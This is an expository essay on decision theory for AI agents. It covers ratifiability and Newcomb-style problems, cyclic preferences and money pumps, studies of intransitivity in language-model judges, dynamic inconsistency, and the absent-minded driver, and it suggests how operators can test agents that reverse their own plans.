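An agent that reasons evidentially can also foresee regretting its choice. In Arntzenius's version of Newcomb's problem, Mary can take box A, which holds $10 or nothing, or take both A and a box with $1. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking A alone has an evidential value of $9 and taking both has a value of $2, so she takes A alone. If she then sees the contents, she will rate taking both $1 higher whatever she finds, and she knows this in advance. Evidential decision theory keeps her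 from going back and forth before she chooses, but it exposes her to a regret that causal decision theory would have avoided.

### Ranking options that all fail the test

Some philosophers keep the causal calculation and look for a way to rank unratifiable options. Weirich (1988) adds a second measure, "backtracking" expected utility, which lets the supposition of a choice also change what came before it. The chooser applies this measure to the ratifiable options. Harper's rule needs mixed options to be freely available, whereas Weirich proves that his method gives a solution in every problem with finitely many options.

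Under Gallow's proposal, the agent supposes it has taken each option in turn, calculates how much better or worse that option makes things than the alternatives would have, and chooses the one that does best in this comparison. If Paul presses, he should expect to have made things 94.5 worse than if he had not. If he doesn't press, he should expect to have made them only 4.5 worse, so he should not press. With servers whose copies always match, an agent that chooses A gets 5 when B would have given 10, and an agent that chooses B gets 0 when A would have given 10. A's shortfall of 5 is smaller than B's 10, so the agent should use A.

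The rule's recommendation can depend on payoffs the chooser expects never to receive. In Schwarz's case of the three cities, a traveller in Aleppo does 9 units better than he would have in Homs, while a traveller in Homs does 5 better than he would have in Aleppo. Gallow recommends Aleppo or Damascus. But if the gas would reduce his payoff by 30 instead of 25, the traveller in Homs does 10 better, and Gallow recommends Homs. If Dionysos predicts correctly, the traveller still gets −1 in Aleppo and −20 in Homs. Gallow accepts this because he thinks a rational choice improves the world, even if making it is evidence that the world is terrible. A designer judged by the payoffs the agent actually receives has little reason to agree.

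Solomon suggests that some of the discomfort with causal decision theory is ordinary caution. In the theory he uses, a risk-averse chooser starts from an option's worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better. For an option with two outcomes:

value = worst + (best − worst) × r(probability of best)

With r(p) = p², if Paul is 95% sure that he is not a psychopath, he values pressing at −100 + 110 × 0.95² = −0.7, compared with 4.5 before. (Solomon's own payoffs are ten times larger, so the value falls from 45 to −7.25.) Not pressing is now ratifiable, so Paul can decide not to press and stick to that decision. Solomon argues that anyone who finds pressing absurd may be reacting to the risk, and that causal decision theory can either allow for this reaction or explain it away. He does not claim that this kind of risk aversion is rational.

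Caution can also lead a causal reasoner to choose a safe option. Solomon discusses a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which a chooser can take an envelope with $40 or one of two closed boxes. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one box, the other holds $100. If he expected her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so a risk-neutral causal reasoner always values at least one of them at $50 or more. She therefore never takes the envelope, and usually opens an empty box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a cautious reasoner with r(p) = p² settles on an 85% probability of taking the envelope.

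Risk aversion has less effect on decisions whose options carry similar risks. It makes no difference in the symmetrical Death in Damascus, and it doesn't change the value of Ahmed's coin. In the server case, the risk function r(p) = p² moves the equilibrium only from 0.67 to 0.73, and neither server becomes ratifiable.

The table applies these rules to Paul and to two servers whose copies always match. The verdicts on the servers follow from the rules but do not appear in the philosophers' work.

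| Rule | Psychopath button | Two servers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest causal expected utility at the moment | Press if less than 1/22 likely to | A if p is below 2/3, B if above |
| Joyce | Either, after leaning 95% against pressing | Either, after leaning 67% towards A |
| Risk aversion, r(p) = p² | Don't press | Either, after leaning 73% towards A |
| Smallest shortfall (Gallow) | Don't press | A |
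| Evidential decision theory | Don't press | A |
| Functional decision theory | Don't press | A, or a 2/3 draw if each copy draws separately |

### When there is no equilibrium

Joyce's answer assumes that there is a stable state in which deliberation can end. Skyrms proved that there always is, but the proof assumes that being undecided is worth the average of the options one is undecided between. Schwarz describes a case in which it is worth less. Suppose that dying is worth −10 and surviving is worth 0, and that Death can foresee how indecision will resolve. A traveller torn equally between the two cities is then certain to die, so his indecision is worth −10. But he doesn't know which city Death is in, so going straight to either looks worth −5. Being undecided is therefore worse than deciding, but once he decides on one city, the other looks better, so nothing he can do is stable.

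Gallow disagrees, arguing that indecision is not something one chooses and that if one leaves it off the list of options, a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't an option but insists that its harms count, since someone may punish or exploit it. Schwarz seems to be right about software. If an agent has not decided by its deadline, its program times out or falls back on some default, and either result has consequences.

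Schwarz lists several possible responses to a decision with no equilibrium. Every choice might be irrational, leaving the chooser in a genuine dilemma. Decision theory might give no answer, it might be indeterminate which choices are allowed, or a backup rule might pick among the unstable choices. To show why a backup rule is tempting, he supposes that Death always foresees where an indecisive traveller will end up but predicts an outright choice correctly only 60% of the time. Choosing either city outright then gives a 40% chance of survival, while wavering gives none. The traveller knows that whichever city he chooses, he will want to switch to the other. It may be right to call every choice irrational, but that gives him no reason to waver.

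### An agent with a deadline

Suppose the server agent and all its copies must submit their jobs within a fixed time. If they take whichever server has the higher causal expected utility when time runs out, the result may depend on how many times they have revised their choice. With k = 2/15, p is 0.5 after an even number of revisions, and A looks better. After an odd number, p is 0.833 and B looks better. Copies with the same code and the same deadline would all stop at the same point, so one more or one fewer revision would determine whether they all get 5 on A or 0 on B.

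On Joyce's view, the designer should keep the revisions small, stop when the two values are nearly equal and let the agent pick. He regards all ways of picking as equally rational, but their payoffs differ. If each copy draws separately with a 2/3 chance of choosing A, the copies get a higher expected payoff than under any fixed tie-breaking rule. The designer still has to choose the method of picking, because the equilibrium doesn't determine it.

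Gallow's rule and evidential decision theory are better suited to a short deadline because each needs only one comparison and no repeated revision. Both select A. However, an evidential agent may pay for good news, as the homeowner does, and Gallow's rule may depend on payoffs that will never occur.

Choosing a whole policy takes the least time during the run, because the designer does the work beforehand. It also removes part of the disagreement between causal and functional decision theory, because the designer's choice of code causes what all the copies do, while one agent's choice does not cause what its copies do. If the others make their predictions after she has written the code, even a designer who follows causal decision theory should compare policies by their payoffs and install the separate 2/3 draw. The theories still disagree if a predictor has already made its prediction before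 she starts.

As in the envelope case, an agent that uses risk-neutral causal deliberation can consistently reject a safe fallback, such as running the job slowly on its own machine, even when the alternatives nearly always turn out worse. A designer who wants the agent to use the fallback has to build in some risk aversion or write the fallback into the program as a rule.

If running out of time is the worst outcome, the program should submit a preset choice just before the deadline, even if the model is still undecided. That choice should be A for copies that cannot draw separately.

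## When preferences run in a circle

An agent can also lack a stable choice when nothing predicts what it will do and its choice gives no evidence about the world. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will always prefer another option to the one it holds. This instability comes from how the agent compares its options. Its probabilities never change, so the test for ratifiability can miss the cycle.

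### How regret can produce a cycle

Regret is one source of cyclic preferences. David Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret theory*, proposed regret theory to explain choices that expected utility theory could not. In regret theory, preferences include a penalty for regret, so an option's value depends partly on what the rejected option would have yielded.

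Suppose an agent has three options and three equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To compare two options, the agent takes the difference between them in each state, multiplies it by its absolute value and adds up the results. A difference of 2 counts as 4, while −1 still counts as −1, so large regrets get disproportionate weight.

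A against B: −1 − 1 + 4 = 2

B against C: −1 + 4 − 1 = 2

C against A: 4 − 1 − 1 = 2

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although all three have an average payoff of 2. Each winner does worse than its rival in two of the three states, but its large advantage in the third outweighs both disadvantages.

The states could instead be criteria for comparing three designs, such as speed, memory use and simplicity. An agent that compared the designs in pairs and chose the one that was better on most criteria would also cycle through them, but in the opposite direction.

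An agent with circular preferences never stops switching if it keeps comparing its current option with one rival at a time. It moves from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B. If each rival is chosen at random, the agent switches on half of the comparisons on average, always in that order. The fixed direction helps to distinguish a cycle from sampling noise, which produces switches in both directions. A cycle needs at least three options, so it can't explain an agent that alternates directly between two plans.

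### Comparing all the options at once

The agent can stop switching if it considers all three options together. Under minimax regret, it works out how far each option falls short of the best one in each state, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The best payoff in every state is 3, so A falls short by 2, 1 and 0, B by 1, 0 and 2, and C by 0, 2 and 1. The largest shortfall is 2 for each option, so they tie and the agent can keep whichever it has.

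The drawback is that the ranking depends on which options are on the list. With only A and B available, A's largest shortfall is 1 and B's is 2, so the agent picks A. If we add an option D that yields 4 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, the largest shortfalls become 3 for A, 2 for B and 3 for D, so the agent picks B. Adding D reverses the choice between A and B even though D is itself a poor option. A coding agent that used this rule could change plans every time it thought of a new idea or dropped an old one, so it should settle the list before it chooses.

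In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden also extend their theory to larger sets of options and show that a person with circular preferences between pairs need not get caught in an endless cycle.

Changing the formula for regret would not remove the circle. In *Transitive regret*, Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) proved that preferences based on regret must be intransitive unless they follow expected utility. Intransitive means that a chooser can prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. With the three options, if a difference of 2 counts twice as much as a difference of 1, every pair scores −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 and the agent is indifferent, as expected utility requires. If it counts for more than twice as much, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If it counts for less, all three results reverse.

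The economist Steven Humphrey describes experiments from around 1990 in which people's choices sometimes formed cycles in the direction the theory predicts. He also describes two rival explanations for the cycles, one of which is that the way the experimenters presented the options influenced the choices.

### Paying to go round

Cyclic preferences can also lose an agent money. The standard argument against them is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) examines in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose an agent trades A for C, then C for B, and then pays a small fee to trade B for A. It prefers each trade to keeping what it has, but it ends up where it started, minus the fee.

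In the example above, the agent would pay up to about 0.24 for every trade. At a fee of 0.2, going round the circle once costs it 0.6 and lowers its average payoff from 2 to 1.4, and it would then go round again. A software agent can lose in this way even if no one exploits it, because each switch uses paid model time and may waste half-finished work.

If the agent knows which offers are coming, it can avoid the standard pump by looking ahead. It sees that after taking B it would accept the last trade and end up with A minus the fee. It prefers C to that, so it makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C without paying.

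Gustafsson accepts this reply but describes another series of offers, the Upfront Money Pump, that defeats an agent that looks ahead. The agent starts with A and knows all the offers in advance:

1. It can pay the fee, keep A and end the dealing.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B and end the dealing.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C or keep A.

At the third offer, the agent would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A minus the fee and B, and if the fee is small, the agent prefers to pay. Again, it could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer.

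Another reply is resolute choice, in which the agent plans to refuse every offer and sticks to the plan even when it would rather have C. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers C at the third offer, refusing it goes against everything the agent then cares about. If adopting the plan makes it prefer A, it has escaped only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which supports the case against them. If the plan makes it unable to accept, it no longer faces the original problem, in which it could still trade. These objections matter less to an operator who only wants to avoid the loss, since a program can refuse further switches.

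Regret theorists reply more specifically that, to someone who cares about forgone options, having A instead of B and having A instead of C may be different outcomes, so her preferences may contain no cycle. Gustafsson answers a similar objection by treating outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Otherwise, one could excuse any series of choices by describing the outcomes in enough detail. He thinks it irrational to care, for its own sake, that one could have kept A, because that loss is already a sunk cost. A regret theorist thinks forgone options can matter, so the money pump alone is unlikely to change her mind.

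### How often language models produce cycles

A model choosing between each pair of three options can produce eight sets of choices, two of which are cycles. A model that answered at random would therefore produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

The largest models do much better than that when the options differ widely. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and combined the answers. In the largest models, the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few cycles when models chose between investments.

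These figures combine the answers from both orders, so if a model always picks the first option shown, its answers count as a tie. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use this habit to express indifference, and found that the combined answers fitted a single utility scale better.

Cycles are more common when models judge texts of similar quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo compared three models' answers to the same instructions, in both orders. Its preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21–23% whichever models it compared, not much better than chance. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts on over 96% of instructions. In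 *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged long answers to questions, the rates of intransitivity were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Asking a judge to reason before it answers may make its preferences more intransitive. In the study by Xu and colleagues, written reasoning reduced the effect of order but increased intransitivity. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more intransitivity with written reasoning, even though the judges' accuracy improved.

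A low overall rate of cycles can hide a few bad cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of triples were cycles, but 33–50% of documents had at least one. The high share of documents is less alarming given that eight summaries make 56 triples. If the triples were independent, a cycle rate of 1% would put at least one cycle in about 43% of documents. On the worst document, one model's choices formed cycles in 30.4% of triples, which is more troubling because it is worse than chance.

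Many apparent cycles are probably close calls that the model was forced to decide. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare school texts and student essays, and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order of the two texts. The rate of strict cycles was then 0.0% for every model. The remaining inconsistencies all involved ties, mostly triples in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie.

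But close calls may not explain everything. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. If a model has one ranking and its choices are equally noisy for every item, then a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

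Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent on its own. Suppose it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It then picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. However, a single ranking can also break the 80% rule if some items are noisier than others. Mazeika and colleagues allow for such differences in noise in their statistical model, so the two studies do not directly conflict.

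Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, and the researchers tested each model on 12 sets of pairs. A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets, whereas random choices would fit a single ranking in about 0.2% of sets. Only 13 sets were consistent with a mixture of rankings. This test is stricter than the one by Chawla and colleagues, who allowed for some random answers and compared how well statistical models predicted the choices.

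Reversing the order of the options also changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to have a neat ranking, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. The models answered without reasoning first, so an agent that deliberates might behave differently.

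### Testing an agent for cycles

All these studies asked isolated questions, so they don't show how often cycles cause agents to reverse themselves. To test a particular agent, the investigator lists the options it considered, restores the agent to its state at the time of the choice, and asks it to choose between every pair. Each pair should appear in both orders, perhaps 20 times per order. Five options make ten pairs, so the test takes 400 short calls. A pair counts as a tie if the winner changes with the order or neither option wins clearly. A cycle is convincing only if each of its three pairs has the same clear winner in both orders.

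If there are no ties, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give a quick way to count the cycles. For n options, where w is the number of rivals that an option beats:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over options of w(w − 1)/2

The first term counts all the triples. The second counts those in which one option beats both others, which are the triples without a cycle. If five plans beat 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 rivals, there are 10 − (3 + 3 + 1) = 3 cycles. Five options can form at most 5 cycles, and random choices would produce 2.5 on average, so this agent is no more consistent than chance. If there are ties, the investigator has to check the triples one by one. If there are too many pairs to test, the investigator can test a random sample of them and count only the triples whose three pairs are all in the sample.

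An agent with no cycles can still be unstable, because it may follow a different ranking in each run. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide who should get priority for housing or emergency care. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen produced the most repeatable rankings, despite having the most cycles on three of the datasets. The investigator should therefore run the whole test twice and compare the rankings.

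If the test finds a convincing cycle, the investigator still has to check whether it caused the reversals. If it did, the original log should show the agent leaving each option for the one that beats it in the cycle. The investigator can then rerun the agent from the saved state and have it choose once from the full list. If the agent keeps to that choice, comparing the options in pairs probably caused the reversals.

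## Plans that the agent's later steps reject

An agent whose preferences contain no cycle can still choose the best plan at the start and reject it later without learning anything new. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) gives the example of people who put a task off until tomorrow, then put it off again the next day. Dynamic inconsistency can occur because an agent's preferences shift as a reward gets closer, or because the agent forgets how far through the plan it is.

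### When a reward gets closer

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who picks the best spending plan today will still follow it later if his means and desires turn out exactly as he expected. Strotz concluded that the person generally won't, because people give a pleasure less weight the further away it is, and that distance shrinks as time passes.

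Suppose a chooser values a reward at its amount divided by (1 + days of delay), and can have either 100 on day 10 or 110 on day 11:

| Viewed from | 100 on day 10 | 110 on day 11 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.09 | 9.17 | 110 |
| Day 1 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Day 5 | 16.67 | 15.71 | 100 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 55 | 100 |

The extra day hardly matters on day 0 because both rewards are far off, but it matters on day 10, when the choice is between having the money now and waiting for it.

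Strotz proved that a chooser is certain to follow such plans only if she discounts at a constant rate. If each day of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, 110 on day 11 is worth 104.5 on day 10, so she prefers it to 100 on day 10. On any earlier day, both rewards are worth less by the same proportion, so her ranking never changes.

The preference in the table changes only once, so discounting alone does not make an agent go back and forth, but it can cause repeated reversals if the agent keeps making new plans. For example, a coding agent might plan to write tests after finishing a feature, then prefer to start another feature and plan to write the tests after that one.

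### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose that on day 0 someone offers the chooser a guaranteed 100.50 on day 10 if she gives up the choice between 100 and 110. The offer is worth 9.14 to her on day 0. What she does depends on how she expects to behave later:

- A naive chooser assumes that she will follow her current plan. She expects to wait for 110, worth 9.17, so she refuses the offer. On day 10 she changes her mind and takes 100.
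- A sophisticated chooser predicts that she will take 100, which is worth only 9.09 now. She accepts the offer and gets 100.50.
- A resolute chooser refuses the offer, waits as planned and gets 110, although on day 10 she would rather have had 100.

Strotz calls the naive chooser a "spendthrift". He says a sophisticated chooser can either bind herself in advance, even at a cost, or choose the best plan among those she will carry out. He thinks people bind themselves less often than one might expect because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. An agent that binds itself likewise loses the chance to respond to new evidence.

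He rejects resolute choice because he thinks it is irrational to follow a plan only on the grounds that it was once the best one. He also doubts that anyone can say whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count. The choice is easier for an agent's operator, since the agent is there to complete a task. If waiting gives a better result for the task, the operator has little reason to respect the agent's later preference for a quick reward.

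### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can lead an agent to reject the best plan even if its preferences stay the same. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a driver sits in a bar planning his trip home along a highway. The second exit takes him home and is worth 4, the first leads somewhere disastrous and is worth 0, and driving past both takes him to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

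If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability p² and gets home with probability p(1 − p):

value = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The driver's best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3 on average. Always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0. He has to draw again at each exit, because if he drew once in the bar and did the same thing at both exits, he would never get home. Drawing once and keeping to the result suited the server job, but it would be a mistake here.

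Now he reaches an exit and reconsiders. Over many trips with this plan, he would reach the first exit every time and the second two-thirds of the time. The probability that he is at the first is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he continues with some new probability p from now on, the trip is worth:

value = 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

His expected payoff is 1.6 at p = 2/3 but 1.8 at p = 1/3, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, so he learned nothing new by reaching one.

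If he makes this change at every exit, he earns an average of only 1 per trip instead of 4/3. The calculation is flawed because it applies the change to his present and future choices but assumes that he used the old plan until now. The same reasoning would already have led him to use 1/3 at the first exit.

If he updates his beliefs to match the new plan, p = 1/3, he is at the first exit with probability 3/4, and the best p becomes 1/2. Repeating the calculation gives 5/12, then 11/24, converging on 4/9 rather than returning to 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find that 4/9 is the only plan he would keep after reconsidering, but its expected payoff is just 1.19.

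### Changing only the present action

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and compare the two actions available now:

Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Continuing from the first exit is worth 2, since he then has a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of ending up at the motel. Both actions are worth the same, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

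The ratifiability test applies here too. If we suppose that the driver has adopted the plan, that fixes how likely he is to be at each exit and what he will do at the other one. Both actions then have the same causal expected utility, so the plan is ratifiable.

It is also the only ratifiable plan. If he always continues, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he always leaves, he must be at the first exit, where leaving is worth 0 and continuing is worth 4. A driver who can't randomise therefore has no ratifiable plan, like Tereza, although nobody is predicting him. The wiki entry *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that the correlation between his two decisions comes only from his imperfect memory.

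The driver's estimate of his payoff still rises from 4/3 to 1.6 when he reaches an exit. A trip that reaches both exits counts twice in an average over exits, and these trips earn more than those that end at the first exit. Aumann and colleagues discuss this effect in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) and point out that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information. A forgetful agent could therefore revise an estimate without any new information in its log to justify the change.

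### What remains disputed

Economists still disagree about whether the driver controls only his present action. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They consider both assumptions reasonable and don't firmly favor either.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) avoids the question by treating the decision at each exit as a separate agent's choice. Piccione and Rubinstein object that two agents could settle on a plan that a single driver can't follow, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. If each agent is equally likely to come first, this plan earns 2 on average.

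Their software version of the problem is harder to dismiss because the driver controls his later choices. At each exit, a program calculates how likely he should be to continue. He can accept the result or replace the program with one that uses a fixed probability at this exit and any later one. If the program gives a probability of 2/3, he will prefer some of the replacements. An agent that can edit its own standing instructions has the same kind of control over its later choices.

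Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* proposes a simpler approach in which the driver remembers or recomputes the best plan at each exit and carries it out, without needing to estimate where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein also regard committing to the 2/3 plan as obviously the right rule, so the dispute matters little to an operator who can write the plan into the program before the run.

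### An agent whose history has been cut

*Conditional Recall* (2025) divides perfect recall into three properties: a player never forgets what she did, never forgets what she knew, and can always tell past from future. Context compression can break any of them, because a summary may omit an edit or a test result, or list events without giving their order.

Suppose an agent must process two batches of data and publish the results after the second. Publishing after the first batch is worth 0, publishing after the second is worth 4, and never publishing is worth 1 because an older version stays online. If the program shortens the agent's history so that the prompt looks the same after each batch, the agent faces the driver's problem.

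The agent resembles the driver in that it draws its action from the same probabilities both times, because the prompt is the same after each batch. At a temperature of zero, the agent does the same thing after both batches, so it earns either 0 or 1.

In other respects, the agent is usually better off. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external memory aid, but an agent can inspect its files, and a saved batch count would raise its payoff from 4/3 to 4. A summary also usually differs from the original prompt, so the agent can tell that some work has already happened.

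The agent can also be worse off than the driver, because the driver knows that he forgets and the agent may not know that it does. An agent that doesn't know this would finish the first batch and plan to continue now and publish after the next one. After the second batch, it would think it had only finished the first and make the same plan again.

Piccione and Rubinstein also mention a driver with uneven memory, who would recognise the first exit but at the second can't tell which one he has reached. An agent whose early history is intact but whose later history has been cut could be in a similar position. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* shows that when a player's information is irregular in this way, the best advance plan can fail the test of changing one action at a time, so the argument from Aumann and colleagues may not apply to such an agent's plan.

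Some agents forget by design. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give the example of a driving assistant that takes over after a human error but isn't allowed to store information about the driver. They also consider an agent running on many machines that don't share all their information, and one that can't remember being tested in a simulation.

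They show that when the agent has imperfect recall and no other players are involved, the best advance plan always passes the one-action test, but worse plans can pass too. Suppose an agent chooses a file format, forgets its choice and later writes a program to read the file. The result is worth 2 if the file and the program both use the new format, 1 if both use the old format, and 0 if they differ. An agent that plans to use the old format for both would go from 1 to 0 by changing either choice alone, so it would keep the worse plan. The problem would not appear in its log as a reversal.

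Finding the best plan is also computationally hard (NP-hard) in general. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues therefore search for plans that pass the one-action test (*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, 2026). On 61 generated problems, regret-matching methods usually found such plans much faster than standard gradient methods, and the plans were at least as good. Each problem specified the payoffs and everything the agent forgets, information an operator rarely has for a language-model agent.

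Restoring an agent's memory can make outcomes worse when several agents interact, even though it is the obvious remedy for a single agent. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) includes an example in which giving one player perfect recall leaves both players worse off. An operator running several agents should therefore measure how restoring memory affects the whole group.

### Evidence from language-model agents

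*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports the closest direct test, a version of the marshmallow experiment. In the original marshmallow experiment, children could eat a treat now or wait for a larger reward. In this version, models had 20 chances to claim 1 point and end the run, and received 2 points if they waited through all of them. The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-3.1.

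The models claimed the smaller reward at the first step in 6.2% of runs and after waiting at least once in another 11.4%, for a total of 17.6%. The later claims look like abandoned plans, but Strotz's kind of discounting can't explain them. The smaller reward is always available immediately, while the larger one gets closer at every step, so a model that waits at the first step has even more reason to wait later.

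Random sampling could produce the same total if the chance of claiming were a constant 0.7% at each step after the first. The character a model was told to play also had a large effect. At any given step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult.

The models' explanations also changed over time. Early ones mostly mentioned desire, while later ones more often weighed costs and benefits or mentioned fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing the way people write about self-control, and don't treat the explanations as evidence of the cause. The eight models are much less capable than the best agents of late 2026.

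Other studies measure patience in single choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. The usual formula divides the amount by (1 + rate × days), so the example with 100 and 110 used a rate of 1. At a rate of 0.005, a chooser would prefer 110 on every day. However, the models' preferences varied with context, and the researchers left the study of agents working over many turns to future research.

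In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose repeatedly between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller amount in one week, with the smaller amount falling from one question to the next. The model switched to the later reward when the earlier one fell to 16 cents, and its answer described this as a common pattern that often involves hyperbolic discounting, the kind shown in the table. But because the amounts changed between questions, the switch shows only how much the model would give up to be paid sooner, not that its preference changed as time passed.

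No published study appears to have offered a language-model agent the same pair of dated rewards at two different times and found that its preference reversed. An investigator can run a simple version of this test from a saved state. The agent chooses between a quick patch in 1 step and a full repair in 5 steps, and then between the same patch in 21 steps and the same repair in 25. If it reliably picks the patch in the first case and the repair in the second, with the options shown in both orders, its preferences depend on delay in the way Strotz described. To check whether forgetting explains a reversal, the investigator can restore the plan and the number of steps completed, as in the earlier test for lost memory.

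## Setting limits on reconsideration and checking that they work

Once an operator knows why an agent reverses itself, they still have to decide how easily it should reopen a settled choice. An agent wastes work if it reconsiders too easily, but it has to reconsider often enough to abandon plans that have failed.

### Intentions that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people handle this problem with intentions, which are commitments to act, distinct from both beliefs and desires. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* explains the theory with a trip to New York to see a musical. Someone who has booked the train and the hotel ignores other ways to spend that weekend. If a favourite artist then announces a concert near home, she may reconsider, which means reopening the question of what to do. She revises her intention only if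 she then changes the plan, and she may well reconsider and still go to New York.

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this theory into a design for a software agent. A filter discards options that conflict with the current plan, and a second check, the filter override, lets through any that seem important enough to consider. The override has to take less computation than deliberating, or the agent might as well deliberate at every step. It will therefore make mistakes, because if it always predicted the result of deliberation, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate. Cariani proposes reopening a decision when a conflicting option is valuable enough on a single dimension that takes almost no effort to assess. For a coding agent, this could be the number of failing tests, which a program can compare without calling the model.

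In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2018) uses intentions to defend causal decision theory against the psychopath button case. In his version, the button deactivates all androids, and Lil is 99% sure that she is human, although pressing would be strong evidence that she is not. Getting rid of the androids is worth 5 to her and dying is worth −100, so pressing is worth 0.01 × (−95) + 0.99 × 5 = 4. Bales takes her options to be intentions. Once she forms the intention to press, she becomes 99% sure that she is an android and values pressing at −94. She therefore revises her intention and decides not to press.

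That decision should make Lil confident again that she is human, and she could start the process over. To prevent this, Bales proposes that rational agents reconsider an intention when they think much more is at stake than when they formed it, and don't reconsider when they think much less is. Lil decided not to press when she thought her life was at stake. Afterwards she thinks only the survival of the androids is at stake, so she keeps her intention. Bales supports the rule with the case of Gareth, who resolves while sober not to drive after drinking, because of the danger. Once drunk, he thinks only a minor inconvenience is at stake, and he should not reconsider.

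If Lil foresees all this and changing her mind lowers her utility by 1, forming the intention to press is worth −1 whether or not she is an android, because she will end up not pressing anyway. She therefore decides against pressing from the start. Bales argues that a change in her beliefs can be a reason to reconsider even if she foresaw it. For example, a boy who resolves never to date girls, knowing he will feel differently later, should reconsider when his feelings change.

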